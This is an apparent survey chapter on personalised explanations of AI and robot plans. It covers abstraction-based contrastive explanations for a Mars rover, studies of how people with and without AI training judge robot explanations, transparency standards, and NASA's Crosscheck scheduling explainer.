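A system with no record of what its user believes can still assume that her understanding of the task is less detailed than its planning model. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati built a method on this assumption in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) and extended it in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021). Their main example is a Mars rover that has to collect a rock sample but drives back to its base first. The detour puzzles both an operator, who knows little about the rover's hardware, and an engineer, who knows a good deal about its power supply. Each has a different alternative plan, or foil, in mind, so they need different explanations.

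### Leaving facts out of a planning model

An abstraction is a planning model simplified by leaving out a set of facts, Λ. The abstraction omits these facts from the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. In the example of the robot and the locked door, leaving out *robot has key* removes the only precondition of *open door*. In the simplified model, the robot can then open the door at once, as the onlooker believed.

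Every plan that works in the full model also works in the abstraction, because there are fewer preconditions to satisfy and fewer goals to reach. But some plans that work in the abstraction fail in the full model, as the door example shows. A user whose mental model is an abstraction is therefore too optimistic. She can see that the rover's plan would work, but she also believes in shortcuts that would fail.

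The rover can sample rock only if it is at the right site, its sample store is empty and its battery is above 75%. Sampling fills the store and brings the battery below 75% again. In a model that leaves out the battery, the rover can sample as soon as it reaches the site with an empty store.

The possible abstractions form a lattice. The rover's own model is at the bottom, each step up leaves out one more fact, and the most naive model is at the top. In the 2021 version of the example, the user may be missing up to five facts: three battery thresholds, whether the store is full, and whether the solar panels are activated. The lattice therefore has at most 2⁵ = 32 models. The rover assumes that the user's mental model is one of them, but it doesn't know which.

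### Two questions about the same detour

The rover plans to drive to the base, perform a reset that recharges its battery, drive to the site and sample the rock. The operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the site and take the sample. The engineer asks why it doesn't drive to the site, charge its battery from the solar cells, and then take the sample. At the start, the battery is not above 75% and the solar panels are not activated. Four models are enough to show what each question reveals:

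| Facts in the user's model | Operator's foil | Engineer's foil |
|---|---|---|
| neither | works | works |
| battery above 75% | fails | works |
| solar panels activated | works | fails |
| both (the rover's own model) | fails | fails |

The operator's foil works only in models without the battery requirement, so his model must lack it. The rover tells him that sampling requires a battery above 75%, that its battery is too low, and that the reset will recharge it. This answer would be useless to the engineer, whose foil already accounts for the battery. Her foil works only in models without the panel requirement, so the rover tells her that charging from the solar cells requires activated panels, and that its panels are not activated.

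However, a question reveals only what the user is missing, not what she knows. The engineer's foil also works in the model with neither fact. A person would infer that she knows about the battery, because otherwise she would have no reason to propose stopping to charge it. The method doesn't make this inference, since it checks only whether a foil works. Because a foil that works in one model also works in every more abstract one, this test can never rule out the most naive model.

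It doesn't need to, because any fact that would make the user's foil fail must be missing from her model, or the foil would not have worked there. The rover can therefore assume she knows none of the five facts and look for the smallest set that makes the foil fail. That set will also be the smallest for her actual model. Sreedharan and colleagues prove this and conclude that uncertainty about the user causes "no loss of optimality". The conformant explanations for the rescue robot had no such guarantee.

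The method works less well when the operator and the engineer ask the same question. In another example from the 2021 paper, a rover returns to its base before driving to a vantage point to observe a sandstorm, and somebody asks why it doesn't go directly to the vantage point. One true answer is that it has to drop off its samples at the base first. Another is that its motors need recalibrating after every 20 miles. Sreedharan and colleagues think an operator may find the first answer easier to understand and an engineer may appreciate the second. But the foil is the same for both people, so the rover can't use it to choose between the answers. By default, the rover gives whichever answer changes fewer statements in the user's model.

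A designer can influence this choice by deciding the order in which facts enter the lattice. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts away groceries. A lay user can understand that medicines go in the medicine cabinet, but few people know what limits how a robot's arm can move. If the designer places the simple facts higher in the lattice, the program adds a penalty to the facts below them, so the robot mentions an arm movement only when nothing simpler will answer the question. This works only if the designer is right about what people find simple.

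The 2018 paper demonstrates the idea on a Fetch robot, which plans to leave a jar of sugar for a human to put on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't put the jar there itself, and the explanation is that it can't reach the shelf. An expert suggests gripping the jar by its lower part, and the robot can answer by simulating the movement to show that its arm would hit the table.

### Finding the smallest answer

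With only one foil, the answer is easy to find. The program adds one missing fact at a time to the most naive model and runs through the foil to see whether it fails. Among the facts that make it fail, the program keeps the one whose explanation changes the fewest statements in the user's model. One fact is always enough, because a foil fails when an action lacks a precondition or the last state lacks part of the goal, and each of these is a single fact.

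The problem becomes harder when the user proposes several alternatives, all of which the explanation has to refute:

1. The program finds the most naive models in which all the foils work.
2. For each missing fact, it lists the foils that fail when it adds that fact.
3. It looks for the set of facts with the lowest total cost whose lists together contain every foil.

The last step is the well-known set cover problem. Suppose there are six foils and three facts with equal costs. Fact A refutes foils 1, 2 and 3, fact B refutes 4, 5 and 6, and fact C refutes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The best explanation is A and B.

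Deciding whether there is an explanation with at most a given number of facts is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can quickly check a proposed explanation against each foil. It is as hard as any problem in NP because one can translate every set-cover problem into foils and facts. It is still probably easier than model reconciliation, because the program has to rule out only the plans the user has named.

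A greedy algorithm is faster. At each step it adds the fact with the lowest cost per newly refuted foil. In the example, it starts with C, which refutes four foils, and then needs both A and B to refute the remaining two, so it uses three facts when two would have been enough.

Sreedharan and colleagues state that the greedy explanation costs at most ln *k* times as much as the best one, where *k* is the largest number of foils that any one fact refutes. This can't be quite right, because the bound is zero when *k* is 1. In the example, *k* is 4 and ln 4 is about 1.39, but the greedy explanation costs 1.5 times as much as the best one. The standard bound for greedy set cover is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which is at most 1 + ln *k*. For *k* = 4, the sum is about 2.08.

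### How long the search takes

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the algorithms on five standard planning tasks, with 30 problems for each. They randomly chose half of the types of fact in each task as possible gaps in the user's knowledge. To create foils, they picked random models from the lattice and made plans that worked there but failed in the full model. With four foils per problem, the averages were:

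| Task | Statements about all the possible gaps | Cost, optimal search | Seconds | Cost, greedy search | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.7 | 17.19 | 25.0 | 18.45 | 10.3 |
| Rover | 192.8 | 10.87 | 203.8 | 11.42 | 49.3 |
| Satellite | 62.7 | 43.27 | 18.7 | 43.88 | 5.9 |
| Woodworking | 154.0 | 28.62 | 24.7 | 30.41 | 12.1 |
| Sokoban | 220.7 | 136.41 | 8.8 | 141.93 | 5.2 |

In the rover task, the greedy search took about a quarter of the time of the other search, and the cost of its explanations was only 5 per cent higher. With a single foil it was slower, taking 19.2 seconds against 7.9, because it first has to work out which foils each fact refutes. Even 49 seconds is a long pause in a conversation, although operators on Earth are used to waiting longer for a signal from Mars.

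In the rover task, the best explanation contained about 6 per cent of what the user might have been missing, compared with 69 per cent in the satellite task. In one rover problem, the simulated user believed that the rover could send back an analysis without collecting a sample. Correcting this took 2 changes to the user's model, while explaining everything took 55.

These experiments measured only the size of the explanations and the time they took to compute. The simulated users were built as abstractions, so the results can't show whether real people's questions fit a lattice. The 2018 paper reports identical figures but describes a different kind of abstraction, in which an action's effects become uncertain if the abstraction removes one of its preconditions. It is unclear which kind produced the figures.

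The 2021 paper also covers foils that would work but cost more than the rover's plan. For example, transmitting data from a hilly area might cost more than from a plain. An abstraction without the fact *hilly* gives each transmission its lowest possible cost, so a user with that model underestimates the cost of her foil. The program adds facts until the foil costs more than the plan. Two facts may raise the cost enough only when added together, so the greedy algorithm no longer applies. In a small test with five problems in each of four tasks, the search took 7 to 10 seconds on average.

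### Abstract explanations in a box-pushing game

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people find abstract explanations easier to use. They had 28 Arizona State University students play a version of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes to marked places. In this version, the player must first turn on a switch. The students knew which actions were available but not what they did or when they could be used, and they had five minutes to finish.

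Whenever a student tried an impossible action, the program treated the student's moves so far as a foil and explained why that sequence failed. For 14 students, the explanation described the whole state of the game, all the preconditions of the action and the complete planning model. The other 14 received an abstract version based on one unmet precondition. Each time they failed again, the program kept the earlier facts and added another.

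| Average | Full explanations | Abstract explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, in seconds | 200.9 | 163.5 |
| Overall workload, 20-point scale | 10.15 | 8.43 |
| Contribution of mental demand | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| Contribution of the student's own performance | 1.19 | 1.71 |

The workload figures come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six kinds of demand and then say how much each mattered. Mental demand accounted for nearly 90% of the difference in workload. The group with abstract explanations scored worse on the performance item, where a higher score means more workload.

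The paper calls the difference in mental demand "particularly significant" but reports no significance test. It also doesn't give the spread of the results, so readers can't run one themselves. With 14 people in each group, a few quick or slow players could account for a difference of 37 seconds. The paper also doesn't report how many students ran out of time.

Even if the difference is real, it supports only part of the method. To keep the waiting times equal, the program picked one of the failed preconditions at random instead of using the researchers' search to choose the level of abstraction. The researchers also didn't vary the students' expertise, so the study can't show that a novice and an expert need different explanations. At most, it shows that people trying to get past an obstacle do better with a short message about that obstacle than with the full set of rules. The students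 were also learning why their own moves had failed, whereas the operator and the engineer want to know why a machine chose its plan.

### Users who believe something false

The method assumes that a less expert user knows less than the planner but believes nothing false. This assumption fails for the rescue commander in the earlier example, who thought corridor A was open when rubble had blocked it, and corridor B was blocked when it was open. An abstraction can represent her first mistake, because the robot can drive through A in a model that leaves out the rubble. No abstraction can represent the second, which made the robot's plan look impossible to her, because every plan that works in the full model also works in its abstractions.

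The engineer's mistake is less clear-cut. She may never have considered whether the panels were activated, which is a gap in her knowledge, or she may falsely believe that they are. Her question would be the same in both cases, and so would the rover's answer, which states both the requirement and the fact that the panels are not activated.

Sreedharan and colleagues generalise this in their 2021 paper. If the user may have false beliefs, her foil no longer shows which facts she is missing, because it may look workable to her for the wrong reasons. The program therefore treats every fact in the planning model as one she could be wrong about. It finds a set of facts that refutes the foil in the most naive model and tells her whether they are true at the start, whether they belong to the goal, and how each action uses or changes them. Her correct beliefs about these facts are then enough to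 refute the foil, whatever else she believes. For example, if the engineer knows that the panels are off and that charging requires them, her plan is refuted even if she is wrong about the wheels.

This result is attractive because the rover can refute a foil without knowing or learning the user's mental model. However, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can be much larger than those of ordinary model reconciliation, since they describe every use of a fact and the user may already know most of those uses. They did not test this extension separately.

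Refuting a foil also doesn't show the user that the rover's own plan is right. The commander could accept that A is blocked and still think the robot was driving into rubble in B. Sreedharan and colleagues treat "how can you do this when its precondition isn't met?" as a separate question, which the user has to ask. Their basic method also requires the user to specify the whole alternative plan. A later extension accepts partly specified foils, like the parent's "why not cook dinner?", but it uses the slower kind of search.

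Finally, the lattice cannot represent a user who knows more than the planner. Even the extension to false beliefs requires that the user's model contain no facts that the planning model lacks. Suppose the engineer proposes a longer route because she knows about a patch of soft sand that nobody entered in the model. Her route works in the rover's model but is longer than necessary, so the method would attribute her proposal to a gap in her knowledge, and the rover would tell her that the route is inferior.

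### Other ways of estimating what a user knows

Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, allow for false beliefs from the start. In their example, five types of supervisor watch a rescue robot, each with different misconceptions. One type thinks that refuelling is unnecessary and that driving through a puddle could break the robot. Questioning every new supervisor to learn her mental model would take a lot of her time, and the questions might change what she believes. The system therefore learns the types in advance from other people.

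As in the earlier approach that learns from people's reactions, a program learns to predict which steps will make sense to someone who has seen certain messages, such as "the robot gains a reward for picking up the first-aid kit". Here it learns this separately for each person and finds the smallest set of messages that would make every step understandable to that person. It then groups people who need similar messages.

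To decide how many groups there are, the program counts the times two members of the same group, given the same messages, answer differently about the same step. The count is highest when everyone is in one group, and it falls as the program separates people with different beliefs. The program chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting barely lowers the count.

When a new supervisor arrives, the robot has no information about her type, and she may not know it either. It shows her the plan step by step, and she marks the steps that don't make sense. The robot gradually infers her type from her answers. It chooses its messages by weighing the effort of communicating them against the downside of leaving steps unexplained. She never has to propose an alternative plan, which helps people who can't say what they would have done instead. But the robot may serve a supervisor badly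 if her mistakes don't match any of the types.

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, treat a user's vocabulary as a sign of her expertise. They assume that, other things being equal, an expert knows more of a task's terms than a novice does. A user may also know a word without knowing how it relates to the task, so her vocabulary can contain terms missing from her mental model.

Their method writes the planning model as logical formulas and simplifies an explanation by "forgetting" terms that the user doesn't know. Before it removes a term, it combines the formulas that contain it, so that their consequences remain. Applied to the rover, an explanation might consist of three statements:

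- The rover has not been to the base.
- If it has not been to the base, its battery is too low.
- If its battery is too low, it cannot sample rock.

Forgetting the battery merges the last two statements into "if the rover has not been to the base, it cannot sample rock." This gives the operator a correct reason for the detour without teaching her about the battery. By contrast, leaving a fact out of a planning model would make sampling look possible. Sreedharan and colleagues teach the user the missing fact, whereas Vasileiou and Yeoh try to explain the plan without it.

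An explanation that leaves out the battery is shorter, but it may not be enough for long. Sampling uses up the charge, so the rover may have to return to the base before it takes a second sample. An operator who was told about the battery can anticipate this, while one who was told only that the rover must visit the base first will be puzzled again.

If the user knows none of the terms in an explanation, forgetting them all could leave only "it can't sample rock because it can't sample rock." Vasileiou and Yeoh therefore set a maximum length for the explanation and forget only as many terms as they need to stay within it.

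A system can also let the user decide how it explains its plans. Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, adapt explanations of a robot's route to the preferences in a user's feedback. The system then doesn't need an estimate of what she knows, but the explanation she prefers may not contain the fact she is missing.

### Do people explain plans by abstraction?

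Abstraction can also help to explain why one plan is better than another. In the earlier study of replanning, people who saw two plans side by side still wanted a reason to choose one over the other. In 2024 Krarup, Coles, Long and Smith proposed a method that removes details from the planning model until the two plans are equally good, then presents the removed details as the cause of the difference.

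*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) uses a delivery task that shows how this works. A driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The grocer is 10 minutes from the depot, the butcher is 20, and the two shops are 15 minutes apart. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. A refrigerated truck goes to the grocer first and drives for 25 minutes, but an unrefrigerated truck has to go to the butcher first and drives for 35. If the program removes the rule about spoiling, both trucks can take the 25-minute route, so the rule explains the extra 10 minutes.

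The researchers measure two properties of such an abstraction. Convergence is the share of the difference between the plans it removes, here 10 minutes out of 10, or 1. Perturbation is the proportion by which it changes the time the original plan takes, here zero. Removing the delivery to the grocer would also make the plans equal, since both trucks would drive straight to the butcher in 20 minutes. But it would shorten the original plan from 25 minutes to 20, a perturbation of 0.2 if we count only driving time. An abstraction with full convergence and no perturbation explains the whole difference without altering the plan the user asked about.

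To find out whether people explain plans in this way, Krarup, Coles and colleagues recruited 20 people online and gave them four tasks. For each task, participants saw the rules and the best plan. They then explained why each of two added constraints led to a worse plan or left no plan at all. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed.

The researchers matched 151 of the explanations, or 94 per cent, to at least one abstraction. They counted 265 uses of an abstraction, and 60 per cent of these removed the whole difference. About four-fifths of those that did also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Fewer than half of the 151 explanations used a single abstraction, although the researchers had expected people to give only one.

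The 94 per cent figure is partly due to a broad definition of abstraction. One participant wrote that an extra trip added five minutes. The researchers classified this as a description, not a cause, but still counted it as an abstraction because removing the driving time would reduce the difference. By this standard, almost any specific reason for a delay is an abstraction. The finding that most abstractions removed the whole difference is more informative, because people could easily have named details that explained only part of it or none.

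The participants included software engineers, carers and therapists, and the researchers saw no notable difference between their explanations. But all of them had read the complete rules of each task, so they did not differ in the way the operator and the engineer did. They also weren't writing for anyone in particular, so they had no reason to adjust their explanations to what a reader knew.

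## The same robot explained to people with and without AI training

The rover's operator and engineer differ in what they know about the rover. People also differ in what they know about AI, which may affect what they make of an explanation even when the task is equally new to all of them. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed 96 AI students and 83 people with no AI background three robots that made identical moves but explained them differently.

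### Three robots, one set of moves

Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a protective dome on another planet. Their only food was at a distant depot, and a robot had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to reach it. Participants could watch the robots on video but not control them.

All three robots ran the same program. Like the game-playing agent in the Oregon study, it used reinforcement learning and always took the action with the highest *Q*-value, its estimate of future reward. The program has no planning model and doesn't search for a plan, so the study is about explaining a sequence of actions, not a plan in the strict sense. The robots differed only in how they "thought out loud":

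- Robot A gave reasons in everyday language. A translation program trained on human explanations produced them, imitating what a person might have thought while making the same moves.
- Robot B announced each move, for example "I will move right", and gave no reason.
- Robot C displayed the *Q*-values as bare numbers. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

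Participants saw each robot succeed and fail. They then ranked the three robots, without ties, on five questions: how understandable the explanations were, how confident they were in the robot, how intelligent and how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance. They also had to write a reason for each ranking.

The group with AI training were students taking an AI course at a large American university. Most were in their third year, and they had already taken exams on this type of learning program. The other group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A knowledge test and self-ratings ensured that the students knew some AI and that the others knew neither AI nor programming. Nobody was over 25, and the groups did not differ significantly in age or education.

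### How the two groups ranked the robots

In this table, "level" means that the difference between two robots was not statistically significant:

| Question | AI students | No AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | reasons, then announcements, then numbers | reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
| Confidence | reasons first, the others level | reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
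| Intelligent | reasons, then numbers, then announcements | all level |
| Friendly | reasons, then announcements, then numbers | reasons, then announcements, then numbers |
| Second chance | reasons first, the others level | reasons and announcements level, numbers last |

Over all five questions, the students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were 2.15 times the other group's, and the other group's odds of ranking the announcements higher were 1.99 times the students'. Both differences are highly significant (p < .001), but they are largely the same finding, because the groups ranked the reasons about equally (p = .32) and there were no ties, so ranking the numbers higher mostly meant ranking the announcements lower. The differences on single questions are less certain, because the significant ones have p-values between .005 and .031 and come from a set of fifteen comparisons.

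Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. This is clear for the students, but the people without an AI background ranked reasons significantly above plain announcements only for friendliness. The group of 83 may have been too small to reveal a modest preference on the other questions. Robot A also made remarks such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", and participants in both groups liked its personality, so some of its appeal had little to do with its reasons.

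### Why people trusted numbers they couldn't read

The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, yet judged the robot with the numbers to be more intelligent, even though all three robots had the same algorithm. Their comments suggest this was because many took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, and they associated mathematics with logic. One wrote that the robot "clearly had an algorithm that worked" but admitted not knowing what it would do next.

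Students also expected the numbers to help them find faults. One said, "As an engineer, I want to fix things", and others thought they could work out the robot's method with pen and paper. A small minority realized that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number.

Some people without an AI background were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent", one wrote. Others associated numbers with precision. This may be why the group ranked the numbers last on every question except intelligence.

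This group also used the robot's announcements in a way the researchers hadn't intended. When the robot said it would move right and then did so, people took this as confirmation that it was working properly. Some read its brevity as confidence. At least one student disagreed, writing that this robot "gave no explanation".

Ehsan and colleagues call both groups' faith in the numbers unwarranted, which seems too sweeping. A *Q*-value doesn't show why the program rates an action highly, so the students were wrong to think they could use it to diagnose the robot's behavior. But the robot always takes the action with the highest value, so anyone who knows which number belongs to which action can predict its next move. If the numbers had been labeled with their actions, they might have been the best of the three explanations for predicting what the robot would do.

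The clearest misplaced trust in the study may be the students' confidence in Robot A, the robot that gave reasons. They had the most confidence in it, although all the robots made the same moves and failed in the same way, so there was no good reason to trust one more than another. A program produced the reasons by imitating human thinking, and they did not describe how the robot chose its moves. The ban on ties exaggerates the students' preference somewhat, because even a participant who saw no difference had to put one robot first.

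### What the rankings can't show

The study measured perceptions and preferences but did not test whether either group could predict the robot's next move, notice a mistake or correct one. As with goal conflicts, people's opinions of an explanation cannot replace such a test. The researchers could have stopped the video before a move and asked what would happen next, as the Oregon study did.

AI training may also not have caused the differences. The students had learned programming as well as AI, and they all came from one university course, while the others were online workers. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in familiarity with technology. They use words such as "many" and "some" to describe how many people gave each reason, which makes it hard to tell how common each one was. The data are also older than the publication date suggests. The team released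 a first version, *The Who in Explainable AI*, in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made talking to an AI system an everyday experience.

Even a real difference between novices and experts isn't by itself a reason to give them different explanations. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), for example, researchers varied whether a robot explained itself and how legible and predictable its behaviour was. They then measured how transparent people found the robot, and recorded people's previous experience with robots. Whether the robot explained itself accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in scores left over by the other factors, and previous experience for 5 per cent (both p < .001).

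Experience was therefore somewhat related to how people saw the robot, but the explanation mattered more. The analysis doesn't test whether experienced people responded differently to the explanation. If an explanation helps everyone equally, designers can give everyone the same one, even if experts start with a better understanding. To justify separate versions, a study would have to show that one version works better for novices and another for experts, preferably in a task with right and wrong answers. Eifler and colleagues' rover task was scored, but its result for experienced users was inconclusive.

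### Standards that sort people by role

Standards bodies have already begun to set requirements for different audiences. The best-known example for robots is IEEE 7001-2021, the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), from a professional association of engineers. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which distinguishes five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, which starts at 0 for no transparency. For robots, three of the levels are, in shortened form:

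| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances | a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 3 | an answer to "why did you just do that?" | a log in a standard format, including the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | an answer to "what would you do if …?" | the same log, with the reasons for those decisions |

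Unlike the levels for investigators, those for users are not cumulative, so a designer could offer the answers without the manual. Level 5 for end users was still undefined in the draft, but according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard has five levels for every group.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot whose only explanation is a good manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues say that merely calling a system compliant would be misleading, and that its makers should give its level for each group. The right level depends on the risks. In one of their invented examples, a firm designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides against a "why" function because the machine has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. The firm does include a log of high-level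 decisions for investigators.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and meaningful in form to the person receiving it. None of the three robots clearly satisfies this definition for a lay user. The announcements are honest and easy to understand but contain nothing about causes. The numbers are honest and come directly from the decision, but a lay user can't interpret them. The reasons are easy to understand, but it is hard to call them honest when the robot didn't use them to choose its moves. The reasons were still the favourite overall, so a designer who relied on user ratings could easily choose an explanation that fails the standard.

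The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are more permissive about explanations for end users. Their technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) says that such explanations can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable if it means leaving out details. For example, if a loan applicant can change only her debt, an explanation can concentrate on the debt. Allowing invented reasons would be much harder to defend, and a user can't tell from the wording alone whether a fluent reason is a simplification or an invention.

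### Expertise is more than one scale

These standards group people mainly by what they do rather than what they know. Winfield and colleagues class end users as non-experts, and investigators and lawyers as experts. But a flight controller who uses a planner every day may know far more about the task than a lawyer who first sees it in court. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) doesn't divide its requirements by stakeholder, because the groups aren't clearly distinct. ISO/IEC keeps the roles but says they overlap, and lists the audience's expertise as a separate property.

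Domain expertise and planning expertise are also separate, and *The Who in XAI* varied only knowledge of AI and programming. Neither group included experts in the robots' task of fetching food across lava, so the study can't show how such experts would have ranked the robots. A mission controller with no AI training, for example, might have wanted to know the height of the lava and the time left before the next boulder, rather than get a friendly commentary or *Q*-values.

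Even among professionals, different training leads people to read the same number differently. Ehsan and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which business analysts took a system's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists wanted to know what kinds of errors the system made. The two groups were using the score for different jobs, and a designer who ranked them from novice to expert would overlook that difference.

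More expertise doesn't always call for a longer explanation, either. Winfield and colleagues note that a naive user may need things explained that are obvious to an engineer. The engineer may want only a technical phrase. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Norton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that fails to pick up an object because it can't find a way to position its arm. It tells a bystander, "I could not reach the object", and tells an expert operator that it found no valid inverse kinematics solution, meaning no set of joint angles that would put its hand in the right place. Both messages are short and describe the same failure, but they come from different points in a chain of causes, in which the robot couldn't grasp the object because it couldn't grab it, and couldn't grab it because it couldn't reach it.

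The right point in that chain can change within minutes. The operator may need only the bystander's message while she is keeping people away from the arm, and the technical one when she repairs it. She may also want both at once. Han and colleagues point out that systems designed for either novices or experts don't allow for this, and that researchers have paid little attention to novices who gain experience over time. After a week of hearing that the robot couldn't reach something, a bystander may want to know why it keeps happening.

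*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) illustrates the problem with a 1983 television interview in which a BBC reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that a proper answer depended on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could lead to further questions. The paper takes this as a reason to judge explanations by how well the whole dialogue satisfies the listener. Satisfaction seems too weak a test for explanations of plans, because people are easily satisfied by numbers they can't read. But the example shows that no single level of detail is right for everyone.

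### Who should choose the detail

The system could deal with these differences by estimating what the user knows and adjusting its explanation automatically. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, similarly requires the technical detail to suit the users' assumed qualifications. Automatic adjustment would help because users can't ask for facts they have never heard of and have no time to adjust settings in an emergency. Users who choose their own explanations may also choose what impresses them. Some of the AI students, for example, would probably have chosen the numbers for finding faults, even though the numbers can't explain faults.

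But automatic adaptation works only if the system measures the right characteristic. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports earlier findings that gender and educational background affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them, but says that understanding of these links is limited. Even if men and women do prefer different explanations, that would be a poor reason to give them different accounts of the same plan.

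*The Who in XAI* provides little support for adapting explanations to AI training. The groups disagreed mainly about the announcements and the numbers, and neither ranked anything significantly above the reasons. A designer who gave *Q*-values to everyone who had taken an AI course would replace the explanation that the AI students in the study liked best. The results are also averages, and individuals within each group will have differed.

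A wrong guess is also hard for the user to notice. If a robot mistakes an experienced commander for a novice and simplifies its explanation, she can't tell from the simple version what it leaves out. Two colleagues might receive different explanations of the same action and lose time working out whether they conflict.

The alternative is to let users choose. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), 8 of 20 participants imagined interactive formats in which they could ask questions, clarify terms and get more detail step by step. They were describing what they would like for privacy and security information, and did not try out such a format or discuss plans. Ehsan and colleagues suggest a similar format for robots, with a reason in ordinary words that the user can "unfold" to see the *Q*-values behind it. This would work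 only if the reason came from those values, which Robot A's did not.

According to Han and colleagues, such a system must store links between the short and detailed explanations of each event, so that a user who asks for more gets a fuller account of the same failure rather than an answer to a similar question. They also describe earlier work by Ehsan and others in which a concise explanation was easier to understand, while a more complete one gave people a better idea of the robot's strategy. Users have reason to want both, and which they need first depends on what they are about to do.

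However, choosing takes effort, and people don't always know when to make that effort. The participants in the rescue study who rarely requested explanations would probably seldom unfold anything. It therefore seems best for the system to use its estimate of the user only to choose the first answer, and then let her ask for more or less. If the estimate is wrong, she can get a suitable explanation by asking one more question.

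Users should get some information without having to ask for it, regardless of how much they are estimated to know. If a robot's battery won't last for the return journey, the person approving the plan needs to know, whatever her training. Similarly, eight participants in the privacy study wanted a brief explanation of the consequences to appear when they switched on a consent option, so that they could review it before the setting took effect. They hoped this would stop people from clicking through notices without reading them.

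More detail won't correct misplaced trust, since a student who expands the *Q*-values may be as impressed by them as before. Ehsan and colleagues propose interrupting the user's first reaction with a prompt or a short delay, and training people on cases where the numbers are wrong. They did not test these measures, and warn that users become dissatisfied if a system constantly makes them stop and think.

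## Two systems for professional users: the Perseverance rover and Airbus cargo

Ehsan and colleagues' study did not vary participants' knowledge of the task, but such knowledge matters a great deal on NASA's Perseverance mission and at the Airbus sites that receive aircraft parts by air. Staff there know the rover or the factory well enough to recognize a bad schedule, though most are not specialists in planning software.

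### An activity that never made it into the schedule

On most earlier NASA rover missions, people fitted the scientists' requests into the rover's day by hand. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Copilot, a program on Earth that does this work, and Crosscheck, a tool that explains Copilot's results. Copilot is a scheduler, which is closely related to a planner. People supply the activities, and it sets the time of each one.

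Every activity comes with a duration, its permitted start times, the equipment it needs and any activities that must come first. Copilot also adds activities that nobody requested. It schedules heating because the rover has to warm its arm and wheels before moving them, waking because many tasks need the computer on, and sleep because the battery gains charge only while the rover sleeps.

Agrawal and colleagues observe that a misplaced activity is usually easier to explain than a missing one. If Copilot schedules a colour photograph after sunset, the staff can see at once from the time that the model lacks a daylight constraint. If Copilot leaves the photograph out, the staff have to work out which combination of constraints ruled out every possible time. The reason may differ from hour to hour, and it may lie in another activity that Copilot placed earlier.

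With older tools, people had to do this work themselves. According to Agrawal and colleagues, staff on the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers could drag an activity along the schedule to its earliest or latest permitted time, but the software gave no reason when it failed to do what they wanted. The operators of Rosetta, a European comet orbiter, could see the successive rounds of scheduling but had to infer the reasons from them.

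### Tracing a missing photograph to two constraints

Copilot places activities one at a time in order of priority. Once it has placed an activity, it never moves or removes it. Suppose the photograph is eighth in line. It takes 20 minutes, has to start between 10:00 and 11:30 for the light, and must come after the arm has brushed the dust off a rock. Copilot leaves it out. (The activities and times are invented, but Agrawal and colleagues give examples of the same kind of failure.)

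Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the order where the photograph no longer fits. It uses binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities with each test. It runs the scheduler with the first three activities followed by the photograph, and the photograph fits. The photograph also fits after the first five, but not after the first six. The sixth is the brushing, which Copilot has scheduled from 11:00 to 12:00 because the arm is measuring soil until 11:00. This search took three runs of the scheduler, and a hundred activities would take about seven. The staff can ignore the seventh activity for now, since changing it would not remove this obstacle.

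In the two tests without the brushing, Crosscheck also drops the rule that the photograph must come after the brushing. If it kept the rule, the photograph would fail only because the brushing was missing.

Next, Crosscheck works out when each constraint would allow the photograph:

| Constraint | When the photograph could take place |
|---|---|
| permitted start between 10:00 and 11:30 | 10:00–11:50 |
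| brushing finished | 12:00–17:00 |
| camera mast free | 9:00–13:00 |

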